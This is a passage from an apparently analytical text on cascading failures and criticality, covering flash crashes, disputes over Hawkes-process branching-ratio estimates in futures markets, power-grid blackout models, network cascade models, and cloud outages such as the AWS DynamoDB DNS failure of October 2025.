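Other flash crashes differed in how much they resulted from a shared cause and how much from feedback. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell about 1% within minutes. This was largely a common-cause failure, because a program that traded on news would have sold in response to the report even if no other program had. Some further selling may have been a reaction to the falling prices, but the news agency's denial was enough for prices to recover.

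The pound's fall on 7 October 2016 had no such obvious trigger. It lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, when few dealers were active, and soon regained much of the loss. The thin market affected everyone, but feedback probably made the fall much deeper. Some banks that had sold options on the pound had to sell more pounds as it fell, to limit their own losses. An automatic pause in pound futures seems to have made things worse, because dealers in the larger main currency market used futures prices as a guide and some withdrew without them. The 2010 pause, by contrast, had covered the market where the crash began.

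The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 combined a strong shared shock with strong feedback. President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell everywhere. Within about a day, exchanges closed over $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 loses the whole $10 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange sells automatically before that point. The sale lowers the price and brings other borrowers closer to their limits.

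The total of $19 billion does not show how many of these sales the tariff news caused directly. Comparing exchanges gives a better idea of the feedback. The token USDe, which is meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on other major markets. The tariff news was the same everywhere, so most of that gap must have come from conditions on Binance. One was that Binance valued traders' collateral at its own market prices, so a local fall in USDe could force more sales there.

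### Why one crash cannot locate the critical point

These crashes show that fast, automated feedback can turn a local disturbance into a market-wide one. They provide much less evidence about whether the market was at a critical point, because a subcritical market can also crash if the initial shock is large enough. The fund's sale in 2010 was a large shock. It changed a single trader's position in the E-mini by more than any other trade that year, and it came when the market was already unusually volatile.

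Even a large avalanche from a small trigger would be weak evidence that a market is critical. An avalanche of more than 100 events is only about five times as likely at R = 1, the critical value, as at R = 0.9. That factor doesn't apply if researchers chose the avalanche because it was large, since both systems eventually produce avalanches of that size. Estimating R for a market requires long records of ordinary trading as well as its worst days.

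### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

Very small flash crashes are common enough to study statistically. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and upward spikes. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The study appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

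Some of these events were slow enough for people to react to. Johnson and colleagues included events of up to 1.5 seconds, and they put the quickest human reaction in many activities at about one second. But most of the events were much shorter than a second. Those that lasted between 100 and 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those that lasted between 900 and 1,000.

Johnson and colleagues found that a power law fit the sizes of events longer than one second well, but the fit broke down when they included shorter events. The good fit rests on a small part of the data, so it is less informative than the breakdown. If fast algorithms had brought the market to a critical point, the fastest events would be an obvious place to look for a power law, but they don't follow one.

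Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to crowding. In their model, each of N agents looks at the last m price movements and picks from a pool of 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. When there are more strategies than agents, few agents act alike and their orders mostly cancel. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and there are few strategies. Many agents therefore buy or sell together.

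| Price movements considered (m) | Strategies | Typical price fluctuation with 1,000 agents, in model units |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8,192 | About 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 102 to 144 |

Price fluctuations grow roughly as the square root of the number of agents when there are many strategies, but in proportion to the number of agents when there are few. Crowding resembles a common-cause failure because agents with the same strategy respond to the same prices in the same way. It also creates feedback because their orders determine the next prices. Under the model, the fastest crashes should not follow a power law, which matches what Johnson and colleagues found.

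Golub and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events, from September to November 2008 and from May 2010, and attributed most to the rules for sending orders to US exchanges. The rules protect the best price that each exchange displays, but not the next-best prices behind it.

Suppose exchange A has orders to buy 100 shares at each of five prices: $10.00, $9.98, $9.96, $9.94 and $9.92. Exchange B has orders for 100 shares at $10.00 and 1,000 at $9.99. A trader who wants to sell 600 shares can send 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and the other 500 to A at the same moment. The price on A drops to $9.92, although buyers on B were willing to pay $9.99. This type of order is called an intermarket sweep order.

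Sweep orders started 67.85% of the events that Golub and colleagues examined. Another 4.64% occurred when an exchange automatically sent part of an order elsewhere and filled the rest at its own worse prices. The remaining 27.51% fitted neither pattern. In one of the events, in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades in that fall were marked as sweep orders.

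If one trader's order caused all 58 trades, there was no cascade, and R was zero. But the marks do not identify the trader, so several programs could have reacted to one another with sweep orders. Golub and colleagues also think high-frequency firms probably caused most of the events, because ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders. They therefore disagree with Johnson and colleagues mainly about whether the market's rules or the interaction of algorithms turned fast trading into crashes. The sample used by Golub and colleagues covers only four very volatile months, and the proportions may differ in calmer periods.

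Both large and small crashes depend on liquidity, the supply of available buy and sell orders. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared very fast price movements in different years and found that liquidity plays a dominant role in how they arise. Displayed orders may not protect against a crash, because they can be withdrawn before anyone trades against them. This happened to the best displayed orders in 38% of the events that Golub and colleagues studied.

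A small flash crash leaves a market thinner and more vulnerable to the next large order for at least a minute, whereas a large avalanche relieves the stress on a sandpile. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices on the affected exchange widened from 0.46% before such a crash to 1.32% in the minute after it.

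## Whether financial markets stay near a critical point

Trading records show when a price changed but not why, so researchers cannot directly count how many further changes each one triggered. They usually infer the branching ratio R from the timing of price changes, using a statistical model called the Hawkes process. Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and seismologists have used it to study aftershocks.

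Since 2012, two research groups have fitted this model to the same futures contract and reached opposite conclusions. Bouchaud and his colleagues at the investment firm Capital Fund Management found that the market had been close to its critical point since at least 1998. The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues attribute that result to errors in fitting the model.

### The Hawkes process

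In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ φ(t − tᵢ).

The background rate μ covers events with causes outside the market, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The response kernel φ is the extra rate that an event contributes after a given delay.

Suppose a price change at first adds 0.08 changes per second to the rate, and this effect fades exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. Adding up the extra rate over all delays gives the average number of changes that the price change directly triggers. This number, the branching ratio R, is the area under φ, which here is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8.

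At R = 0.8, the average avalanche has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 events, including the outside event that started it, so four events in five are responses to earlier ones. If an outside event arrives every ten seconds, the price changes every two seconds on average.

Researchers fit the model by finding the μ and φ that make the observed event times most probable. The more events the fit attributes to earlier events rather than to the background, the higher R is. The two groups disagree mainly about how to divide events between these two sources.

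### Opposite results from one contract

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied the E-mini, the futures contract in which the 2010 flash crash began. They used 24 million changes in the mid-price, the average of the best buying and selling prices, from 1998 to 2010. They assumed that responses fade exponentially and fitted the model separately to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. R was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise to the growth of automated trading.

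Filimonov and Sornette chose short windows because trading conditions change during the day. When they tried one-hour windows, a statistical test rejected more than half of the fits. But a short window leaves out the effect of events before it began, so they acknowledged that their estimates were probably too low.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted E-mini trading from 1998 to 2011 in two-month periods. They used a response kernel that falls as a power of the delay, so an event can still have some influence weeks later. R fluctuated around 1 throughout. Only the shortest reaction time changed, falling steadily as trading became faster.

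This change could explain the rise that Filimonov and Sornette had found. For a simple version of the kernel that Hardiman and colleagues fitted, the share of the response that arrives more than T seconds after an event is

(τ₀/T)^0.15,

where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time. If τ₀ is one second, about 32% of the response arrives after more than half an hour, and a 30-minute window captures the other 68%. If τ₀ is a hundredth of a second, the window captures 84%. R would therefore seem to rise from at most 0.68 to 0.84 even if its true value were always 1. Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They generated events with R = 1 and ever shorter reaction times, applied the other group's method, and found an R that was below 1 and rising.

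There is also a mathematical argument for R = 1. Busy periods in markets tend to persist, and the correlation between activity at different times fades so slowly that its sum over all delays appears to be infinite. In a Hawkes process with a constant background rate μ, this sum is proportional to 1/(1 − R)², which is infinite only at R = 1. Taken literally, R = 1 would also mean that nothing outside the market ever moves prices, because μ would have to be zero for the average rate of events, μ/(1 − R), to stay finite. A real market could therefore be very close to the critical point but not exactly at it.

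### How a changing background imitates criticality

The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains that triggering makes the number of events vary more than it would if events were independent. Over long periods, the variance of that number divided by its mean is 1/(1 − R)², so this ratio can be used to estimate R. The argument fails if the background rate changes.

A more active market can look closer to critical even when price changes never trigger one another. Suppose outside news produces about 8,000 changes on quiet days and 12,000 on busy ones, and both kinds of day are equally common. The mean is then 10,000 and the variance is about 4.01 million, so the ratio of variance to mean is 401. This gives an estimate of R = 0.95, although the true value is zero. With 80 and 120 changes a day, the estimate would be 0.55.

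Real markets vary more than this. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) reports that daily activity in the E-mini changed by a factor of two to five within two-month periods. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual pattern of a trading day, with its lull around lunchtime, but not for differences between days.

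Filimonov and Sornette then fitted the model to data they had generated with a known R. The table shows some of the results.

| Simulated events | True R | Fitted R |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the daily activity of the real market | 0 | About 1 |
| Independent, but recorded in one-second batches and treated as precise to a millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two periods whose background rates differ by 40% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
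| Two periods with different branching ratios | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One gap in a hundred replaced by a very long one | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The usual goodness-of-fit check for Hawkes models did not reveal the error in the first case. The long gaps caused problems only with a power-law kernel, which is flexible enough to fit a long gap as a slow response.

The search for the best fit can also stop too early. For March and April 2001, Filimonov and Sornette found a best fit with R = 0.08, but a search from a different starting point ended at a worse fit with R = 1.11, close to the value Hardiman and colleagues had published. The better fits gave low values of R until 2002, rising values until 2006, and values between about 0.8 and 1.1 after that. The choice of fit therefore explains the disagreement about the early years much better than the disagreement about the later years, for which the objection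 depends on the other biases.

Each group has used simulated data to show that the other group's method can give the result that group reported even when the market's R is very different. Neither simulation shows what R is in the real market.

In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (2019), Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette allowed the background rate to vary and used a statistical criterion to decide how much it could vary. With this method, they strongly rejected the hypothesis that the markets they studied were critical.

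But a flexible background can cause the opposite error. If traders respond to one another for a whole day, the fit may attribute their activity to an outside cause, which makes the estimate of R too low. The disagreement is therefore about slow feedback, over hours or days, which looks almost the same as a slow change in outside conditions when the only data are event times. Records that show which program responded to which order would be much more informative.

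### Estimates from 2026

*Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) found a further source of error in US share prices. More than a dozen exchanges send their quotes to a central processor, which publishes the best prices. Suppose a share has a best buying price of $20.00 and a best selling price of $20.01, and both rise by a cent. If the new buying price reaches the processor 0.6 milliseconds before the new selling price, both prices briefly stand at $20.01. The mid-price therefore rises in two half-cent steps, and a Hawkes model counts the second as a response to the first.

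About half of the recorded changes in the shares that Lee studied were of this kind. The sample covered 14 months in 2016 and 2017 and included eight heavily traded shares, most of which nearly always had the minimum one-cent gap between buying and selling prices. Fits to the raw data gave about three times as much triggering within one second as fits to cleaned data. According to Lee, the branching ratio estimated from raw data is roughly 0.5 plus half the true ratio, so a true R of 0.4 would appear as 0.7. This error does not affect the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange.

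The value of R remained uncertain even after the data were cleaned. Lee let the background rate change every half hour of every day, but R still depended on how finely that rate varied, and two standard criteria for choosing the level of detail gave different answers. The amount of triggering within one second was stable, so Lee recommends reporting that instead. It is a useful measure of fast feedback, but it cannot show whether the whole market is critical.

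Sornette has proposed that R may cross the critical point for short periods. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) reports simulations in which R was 0.65 most of the time and 1.35 during one short episode. R averaged 0.79 over time, but a fit that assumed a constant R typically gave 0.96 and could not rule out R = 1 in 86% of the runs.

If this explanation is right, a market is usually well below its critical point and occasionally far above it, which could be more dangerous than staying at R = 0.96. Such a market would also not be self-organized critical, because it would pass through the critical point instead of staying there. So far, Sornette has applied the method in detail to an outbreak of MERS, where it found such an episode, but not to a market.

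Two other studies add less. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) reports a branching ratio for herding among retail investors that is below 1 but rising from year to year. It also found that conditions were not stable over the period, so the trend is hard to interpret. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the exchange where the E-mini trades, recommends treating a fitted R of exactly 1 as a sign of changing conditions, a wrong kernel or a numerical problem.

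### Price jumps without news

Large price movements should usually coincide with news if outside events cause most of them. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, compared the prices of 300 shares on the New York Stock Exchange from 2015 to 2019 with Bloomberg articles that named the companies in their headlines. They counted a one-minute price movement as a jump if it was more than about four times as large as usual, and grouped jumps that followed one another closely. Only 1,073 of the 106,680 groups, or 1%, began between one minute before a news story and four minutes after it.

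This figure overstates how many jumps come from feedback. Companies release most of their important news outside trading hours, when the study did not look for jumps. A large order can also move a price without any news. A jump caused by the fund's sale that preceded the 2010 flash crash would count as a jump without news, although the sale was an outside shock to the other traders.

The way volatility changes around a jump is better evidence. Volatility rose abruptly and fell quickly around jumps with news, but around jumps without news it began to rise up to 75 minutes beforehand and fell more slowly afterwards. Between 10 and 100 minutes after a jump, the excess volatility fell by about 80% if there was news and by about 60% if there was none. These differences also appeared in individual jumps. Given a random pair of jumps, one with news and one without, a simple classifier that used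 only the shape of the volatility picked the one with news 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A Hawkes process very close to R = 1 can reproduce both rates of decline with one adjustable number, θ. If the response kernel falls as 1/t^(1 + θ), excess volatility should fall as 1/t^(1 − θ) after an outside shock and as 1/t^(1 − 2θ) after a jump that builds up within the market. With θ = 0.3, the predicted exponents are 0.7 and 0.4, and the measured exponents were 0.68 and 0.40.

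But the model also predicts that, without news, volatility should be about the same before a jump as after it, and the measured excess was less than half as large before jumps as after them. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that price trends may add feedback that the model leaves out, or that news about some of the jumps was missing from the database. They acknowledge that a changing background may explain part of the apparent long memory, and they treat the critical process as a convenient description of the data.

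Their results strongly suggest that many jumps come from feedback, but a market need not be critical for this to happen. At R = 0.8, most events are already responses to earlier ones. The study also excluded jumps in more than 30 of the 300 shares at once, to leave out general economic news. It therefore provides no direct evidence about the market-wide cascades that matter most for safety.

### Why market-makers might keep a market fragile

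Bouchaud proposes a mechanism that could bring markets close to a critical point. Market-makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, called the spread. They lose money when the price moves against them before they can resell. Competition narrows spreads until market-makers barely break even, so a small rise in volatility can make their business unprofitable. Some then withdraw or widen their spreads. With fewer orders in the market, each trade moves the price further, which raises volatility again.

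Suppose a market-maker earns 1 cent per share and loses an average of 0.6 cents to price movements. If these losses grow in proportion to volatility, volatility has to rise by 67% before the business loses money. If competitors force its earnings down to 0.62 cents, a rise of just over 3% is enough. The gap between earnings and losses is a safety margin for the whole market, but a market-maker that keeps a wide gap loses customers to cheaper rivals. A program that can estimate the break-even point more precisely can quote prices closer to it.

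Marcaccioli and colleagues found some support for this sequence. Before jumps without news, volatility started to rise well before orders became scarcer, which happened about 15 minutes before the jump. The change in orders was weak, but their data had only one snapshot a minute, so they could not observe a withdrawal that took seconds.

The mechanism explains why a market might become fragile, but not why it would stay at R = 1. Competition slowly loads the market by narrowing spreads. Spreads that widen after a disturbance could restore the margin until competition narrows them again. This cycle would be self-organized criticality if small disturbances widened spreads just enough to stop the feedback. If most market-makers withdraw together instead, the market has a tipping point. Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring how far spreads are above break-even before and after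 disturbances of different sizes.

Hardiman and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was still no detailed explanation of why markets should be exactly at a critical point. In 2026, Bouchaud still considered markets the best-developed case of self-organized criticality in economics and described estimates of R as consistently close to 1. That description leaves out the results of Wheatley and colleagues. Bouchaud did concede that the wider field has "many more narratives than we have hard empirical evidence".

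### Whether automation brought markets closer to criticality

The case that automation raised R depends mainly on estimates that Filimonov and Sornette published in 2012, but most of the increase they found came before high-frequency trading was widespread. R rose from 0.3 to 0.6 between mid-2000 and late 2002. They report that high-frequency trading made up less than 10% of orders for US shares in the early 2000s and more than 60% of trading by 2009. From 2007 to 2010, when it was already widespread, R stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Other forms of automation may have spread earlier, but the estimates do not separate their effect from that of the market turmoil after the dot-com bubble.

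If Hardiman and colleagues are right, the market was already near its critical point in 1998, and automation could not have brought it much closer. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) also suggests stability, reporting that the probability of price jumps has changed much less than volatility has.

Both groups agree that feedback within half an hour became stronger as trading sped up. Hardiman and colleagues attribute this to the same responses arriving sooner. Even if R did not change, making every response a hundred times faster would shorten a ten-minute cascade to six seconds, too fast for people to interrupt.

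These estimates also treat every price change alike, whatever its size or direction. A long avalanche of tiny changes up and down can leave the price where it started and harm nobody. So an R close to 1 for price changes does not mean that R is close to 1 for forced sales or bankruptcies, which are rarer and more serious.

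## Cascades in power grids and cloud computing

After a large blackout, engineers can spend months establishing which power line failed first and how each failure led to the next, whereas trading records rarely show what caused a price change. The case for self-organization in infrastructure is also best developed for power grids, because researchers have modeled the feedback that could hold a grid near its critical point.

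When a high-voltage line fails, its power immediately shifts to other lines, some far away. Protective equipment disconnects any line that carries too much power, so one failure can cause the next. In August 2003, such a cascade cut power to 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada.

### Growing demand against repairs

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch and David Newman introduced their blackout model in *An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts* (2001) and reviewed its results in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007). In the model, rising demand slowly uses up the spare capacity of power lines, and engineers restore some of it after each blackout.

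A city with three identical power lines shows how the cycle works. At first, demand is 180 megawatts and each line can carry 100 megawatts. Demand grows by 2% a year. Once a year, one line trips for a random reason, such as contact with a tree, and the other two have to carry the city's full demand.

| Year | Demand | Limit of each line | Share of the limit in use | Load on each remaining line after a trip |
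|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 100 | 60% | 90 |
| 5 | 199 | 100 | 66% | 99 |
| 6 | 203 | 100 | 68% | 101 (blackout) |
| 10 | 219 | 110 | 66% | 109.7 |
| 11 | 224 | 110 | 68% | 112 (blackout) |

After the blackout in year 6, engineers raise the limit of every line to 110 megawatts. This lowers the load to 61% of the limit, but demand catches up within five years. The load keeps returning to about two thirds of the limit, the point at which two lines can no longer carry the load of all three. The first repair would end the blackouts if demand stopped growing. Without any repairs, there would be a blackout every year.

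The full model, OPA, applies the same cycle to networks with more than a hundred nodes. In each round, all demand rises by a small percentage and some lines fail at random. A program reassigns production among the power stations to meet demand at the lowest cost, and cuts off customers only if it has to. Lines that are still overloaded may then trip, and the program reassigns production again until no more do. After a blackout, the model slightly raises the limits of the lines involved. It also adds generators when reserves run low.

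In one simulation, the average load settled at about 70% of the lines' limits while demand kept growing. Unlike the city's blackouts, which are always complete, cascades in a large network stop at different points because the lines have very different margins. Blackout sizes on a network of 382 nodes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.6. A larger blackout involves more lines and therefore leads to more upgrades, so the grid is less likely to overshoot its critical point than if every failure led to the same large, late response.

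The model needs some tuning. Dobson and colleagues obtained the power law when they suitably coordinated new generators with line upgrades and rising demand. Real utilities have good reasons to coordinate these too, but the power law arises less automatically than in a sandpile.

### How load determines the branching ratio

A simpler model by the same group, CASCADE, shows why the critical point depends on load. It has 1,000 components, each of which fails if its load exceeds 1. Their initial loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. A small disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and so does each failure.

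In this model, R is the average number of components that one failure pushes over the limit. If the average load is 0.6, the loads range from 0.2 to 1, and on average about 0.5 components lie within 0.0004 of the limit, so R is about 0.5. If the average load is 0.8, the components are spread over half that range, and R is 1. In general, R = 0.2/(1 − L), where L is the average load.

| Average load | R | Chance of no failures | Large cascades |
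|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Practically none |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Power law with an exponent of about 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail in 80% of cases |

Raising the average load from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles R, and from there a rise of only 0.1 doubles it again.

### What blackout records can show

Dobson and colleagues compared the model's results with records of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, and the two distributions had similar shapes. Exponents for North America range from 1.3 to 2.0, depending on the data and the measure of size. Those for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China are between 1.6 and 1.9.

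An exponent in this range makes large blackouts important even though they are rare. At 1.6, there are about a quarter as many blackouts between 100 and 1,000 megawatt-hours as between 10 and 100. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size, the larger blackouts still cost 2.5 times as much in total.

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) also analyzed the order in which blackouts occurred. It found moderate correlations over long periods, and a sandpile model gave results of the same form. It concluded that the data "seem consistent with" self-organized criticality.

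But the records contain few large events, and Clauset and colleagues could not rule out other distributions for US blackouts.

Weather is another possible explanation. A severe storm can bring down hundreds of lines without any of them overloading another. The eastern and western grids of North America have similar distributions of blackout sizes, but this doesn't rule out weather, because storms hit both. Records of when and where each line failed would better distinguish storm damage from overloads, because storm damage follows the storm's path, while overloads can occur far outside it.

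Highly optimized tolerance could also produce the heavy tail, if engineers concentrate protection where they expect trouble. Stubna and Fowler fitted such a model to the North American data, both for power lost and for customers affected. Their model has two adjustable parameters and assumes that blackouts spread along a line, which is a poor description of a grid. It fitted better when they assumed that engineers misplace some protection. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for their explanation, but it confirms that the distribution alone cannot show which mechanism produced it.

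Changes in electricity demand offer a more direct test of the feedback. Dobson and colleagues assumed in 2007 that North American demand would keep growing at its historical rate, but US electricity use hardly grew over the next decade. According to the model, repairs should then have outpaced the growth in load and made blackouts rarer, unless utilities found other ways to use their lines more heavily. Researchers could compare line loads and blackouts before and after the slowdown, correcting for weather. Dobson and colleagues called it an open question how close real grids are to the balance their model predicts.

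### More connections can stop a failure or spread it

Duncan Watts's *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002) describes agents that fail once a certain share of their neighbors have failed. Suppose six agents form a ring, each with two neighbors and a threshold of 40%. If agent 1 fails, agents 2 and 6 have each lost half their neighbors, so they fail too. Agents 3 and 5 fail next, and then agent 4.

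If each agent is also connected to the one opposite, the failure of agent 1 leaves its three neighbors with two of their own three neighbors still working, and the cascade stops. But if agents 1 and 3 fail together, agents 2, 4 and 6 each lose two of their three neighbors and fail, and then agent 5 fails too. The new connections protect the ring from any single failure but not from every pair of simultaneous failures.

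The same trade-off occurs in large random networks. With a threshold of 20%, an agent with up to five connections fails when one neighbor does, while an agent with six or more survives. Consider an agent that has just lost a neighbor and has m other connections. It exposes m more agents to failure if m is at most four, and none otherwise. The branching ratio is therefore

R = P(1) + 2P(2) + 3P(3) + 4P(4),

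where P(m) is the probability of having m other connections.

| Average number of connections | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

At first, more connections give a failure more ways to spread. Beyond about three, adding connections mainly makes each neighbor matter less. Watts found that cascade sizes follow a power law near the lower boundary, where there are barely enough connections for a cascade to spread. Near the upper boundary, almost every failure stays small, but a rare one takes down nearly the whole network. A long record of contained failures is therefore poor evidence that a densely connected system is safe.

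In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai studied how overloads spread through a network. In their model, a node's load is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is a fixed percentage above its normal load. When a node fails, the routes change, and any node that is now overloaded fails too.

Suppose two regions have four sites each, and all traffic between the regions passes through one gateway in each. The shortest path between the gateways goes through node X, and a longer one goes through Y and then Z. All 16 routes between sites in different regions use X. Y carries only the four routes between Z and the sites in the region next to Y, and Z carries only the four between Y and the sites in the other region. If X fails, the load on Y and Z rises from 4 to 20. With 50% spare capacity they can carry only 6, so they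 fail too and the regions lose contact. Networks in which a few nodes carry most of the traffic usually survive random failures, but can collapse if one of those nodes fails.

Sharing work more widely also has mixed effects. A hundred servers that run at 85% of capacity and share all their work can lose 15 servers, but losing a 16th overloads all the rest. If the same servers work in ten separate groups, each group can lose only one server, but the collapse of one group does not affect the others.

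*A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) simulates this trade-off for airports. When an airport fails in the model, a share of its load passes to other airports and the rest disappears. When that share was 50%, no cascade affected more than 16 airports. At higher shares, the layout of the network mattered more.

| Layout | Large cascades, 75% of load passed on | System-wide cascades, 99% passed on |
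|---|---|---|
| Routes through a few hubs | 6.4% | 37.1% |
| Many direct routes | 7.7% | 61.6% |
| Separate regions with few links | 2.0% | 32.7% |

Separate regions contained most cascades when a quarter of the load disappeared at each step, but gave much less protection when almost no load disappeared. Salvaña and colleagues also conclude that the real US air traffic network is self-organized critical, because the numbers of disrupted airports lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This is weak evidence, especially since one storm can disrupt many airports at once.

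Two networks that depend on each other can be more fragile than either alone. Buldyrev and colleagues described this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), using the example of power stations that need a communications network, which in turn needs their power. A single random network with an average of four connections per node breaks up gradually, and loses its last large connected part when 75% of its nodes have failed. If every node also depends on a partner in a second such network, the system collapses abruptly after only 39% of the nodes in one network fail. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it practically none do.

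### Overload that outlasts its cause

Computer services can also have a tipping point. In a metastable failure, a service stays overloaded after the original problem has gone because the overload creates more work, often through retried requests. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

A hypothetical service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If an answer takes too long, the user's program abandons the request and retries, up to twice. If a brief fault creates a queue so long that every answer arrives too late, the 700 requests become 2,100 attempts a second, more than twice the service's capacity. Repairing the fault doesn't end the overload, because the service spends all its time on requests that users' programs have already abandoned. It can recover on its own only if demand falls below 333 requests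 a second, so that even three attempts per request fit within its capacity.

Between 333 and 1,000 requests a second, the service can therefore be either healthy or stuck. To rule out a metastable failure, an operator would have to leave two thirds of the capacity idle or change how programs retry. Running at 70% of capacity looks safe on normal days, so an optimizing agent that measures only cost and normal performance has no reason to stay below 33%.

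### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, an outage began at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to programs that update the domain name system (DNS) records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. Other programs use these records to look up a service's internet address by its name.

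One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans for distributing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the one in use.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote that plan with its own older one, because its earlier check was out of date. Meanwhile, the second Enactor was deleting old plans, including the one the slow Enactor had just applied. The deletion erased every address for the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

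Amazon ran three Enactors so it could keep updating records if one failed, but this failure could happen only with more than one Enactor. Testing a single Enactor would not have revealed it.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit new work and begin restarting an overloaded management system |
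| 5:28 a.m. | The management system recovers, and a backlog of network updates starts to build up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off the automatic removal of load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network updates return to normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

About 12 of the 14.5 hours came after engineers had restored the record. Much of the delay began in the system that starts new virtual servers. To use a physical machine, this system needs a lease, which it renews by regularly checking the machine's state. The checks relied on the database, so leases expired while it was down. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out. It then queued new attempts, which kept it overloaded. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for it and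 ended it by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

During the recovery, new virtual servers started before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was healthy. The checks took load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, out of service and returned them when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and led another automatic process to remove more capacity. Errors fell after engineers turned that process off.

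The cascade spread through services that needed the database or new servers, but virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. These programs followed fixed rules and did not learn, but AI agents that manage capacity could interact in the same way if each acts on information that another has made out of date.

### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organizations had serious outages within six days in November 2026. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates the first to 11 November, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) dates it to 12 November.

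| Date | Organization | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden software defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Incompatible routers that flooded the network with messages |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Unspecified technical problem |
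| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patching |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected, and the causes they reported support this. For example, the Microsoft defect dated from a fix in July, while the FAA's contractor blamed a recent upgrade from copper to fiber cable. The FAA had not confirmed the contractor's explanation by the end of November, according to CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026).

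How surprising seven independent outages in a week would be depends on how common such outages are. If they average one a week, only about 0.4% of years include a week with seven or more. The figure rises to 21% at an average of two a week and 83% at three. Journalists may also report smaller failures more readily after a large one, which makes a cluster look denser than it is.

The outages could still share a background cause without triggering one another. AI tools have been finding more security flaws, which forces organizations to patch their systems quickly, and hurried patches can cause outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for the programming language PHP. No similar evidence links PHP patches to the other six outages, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

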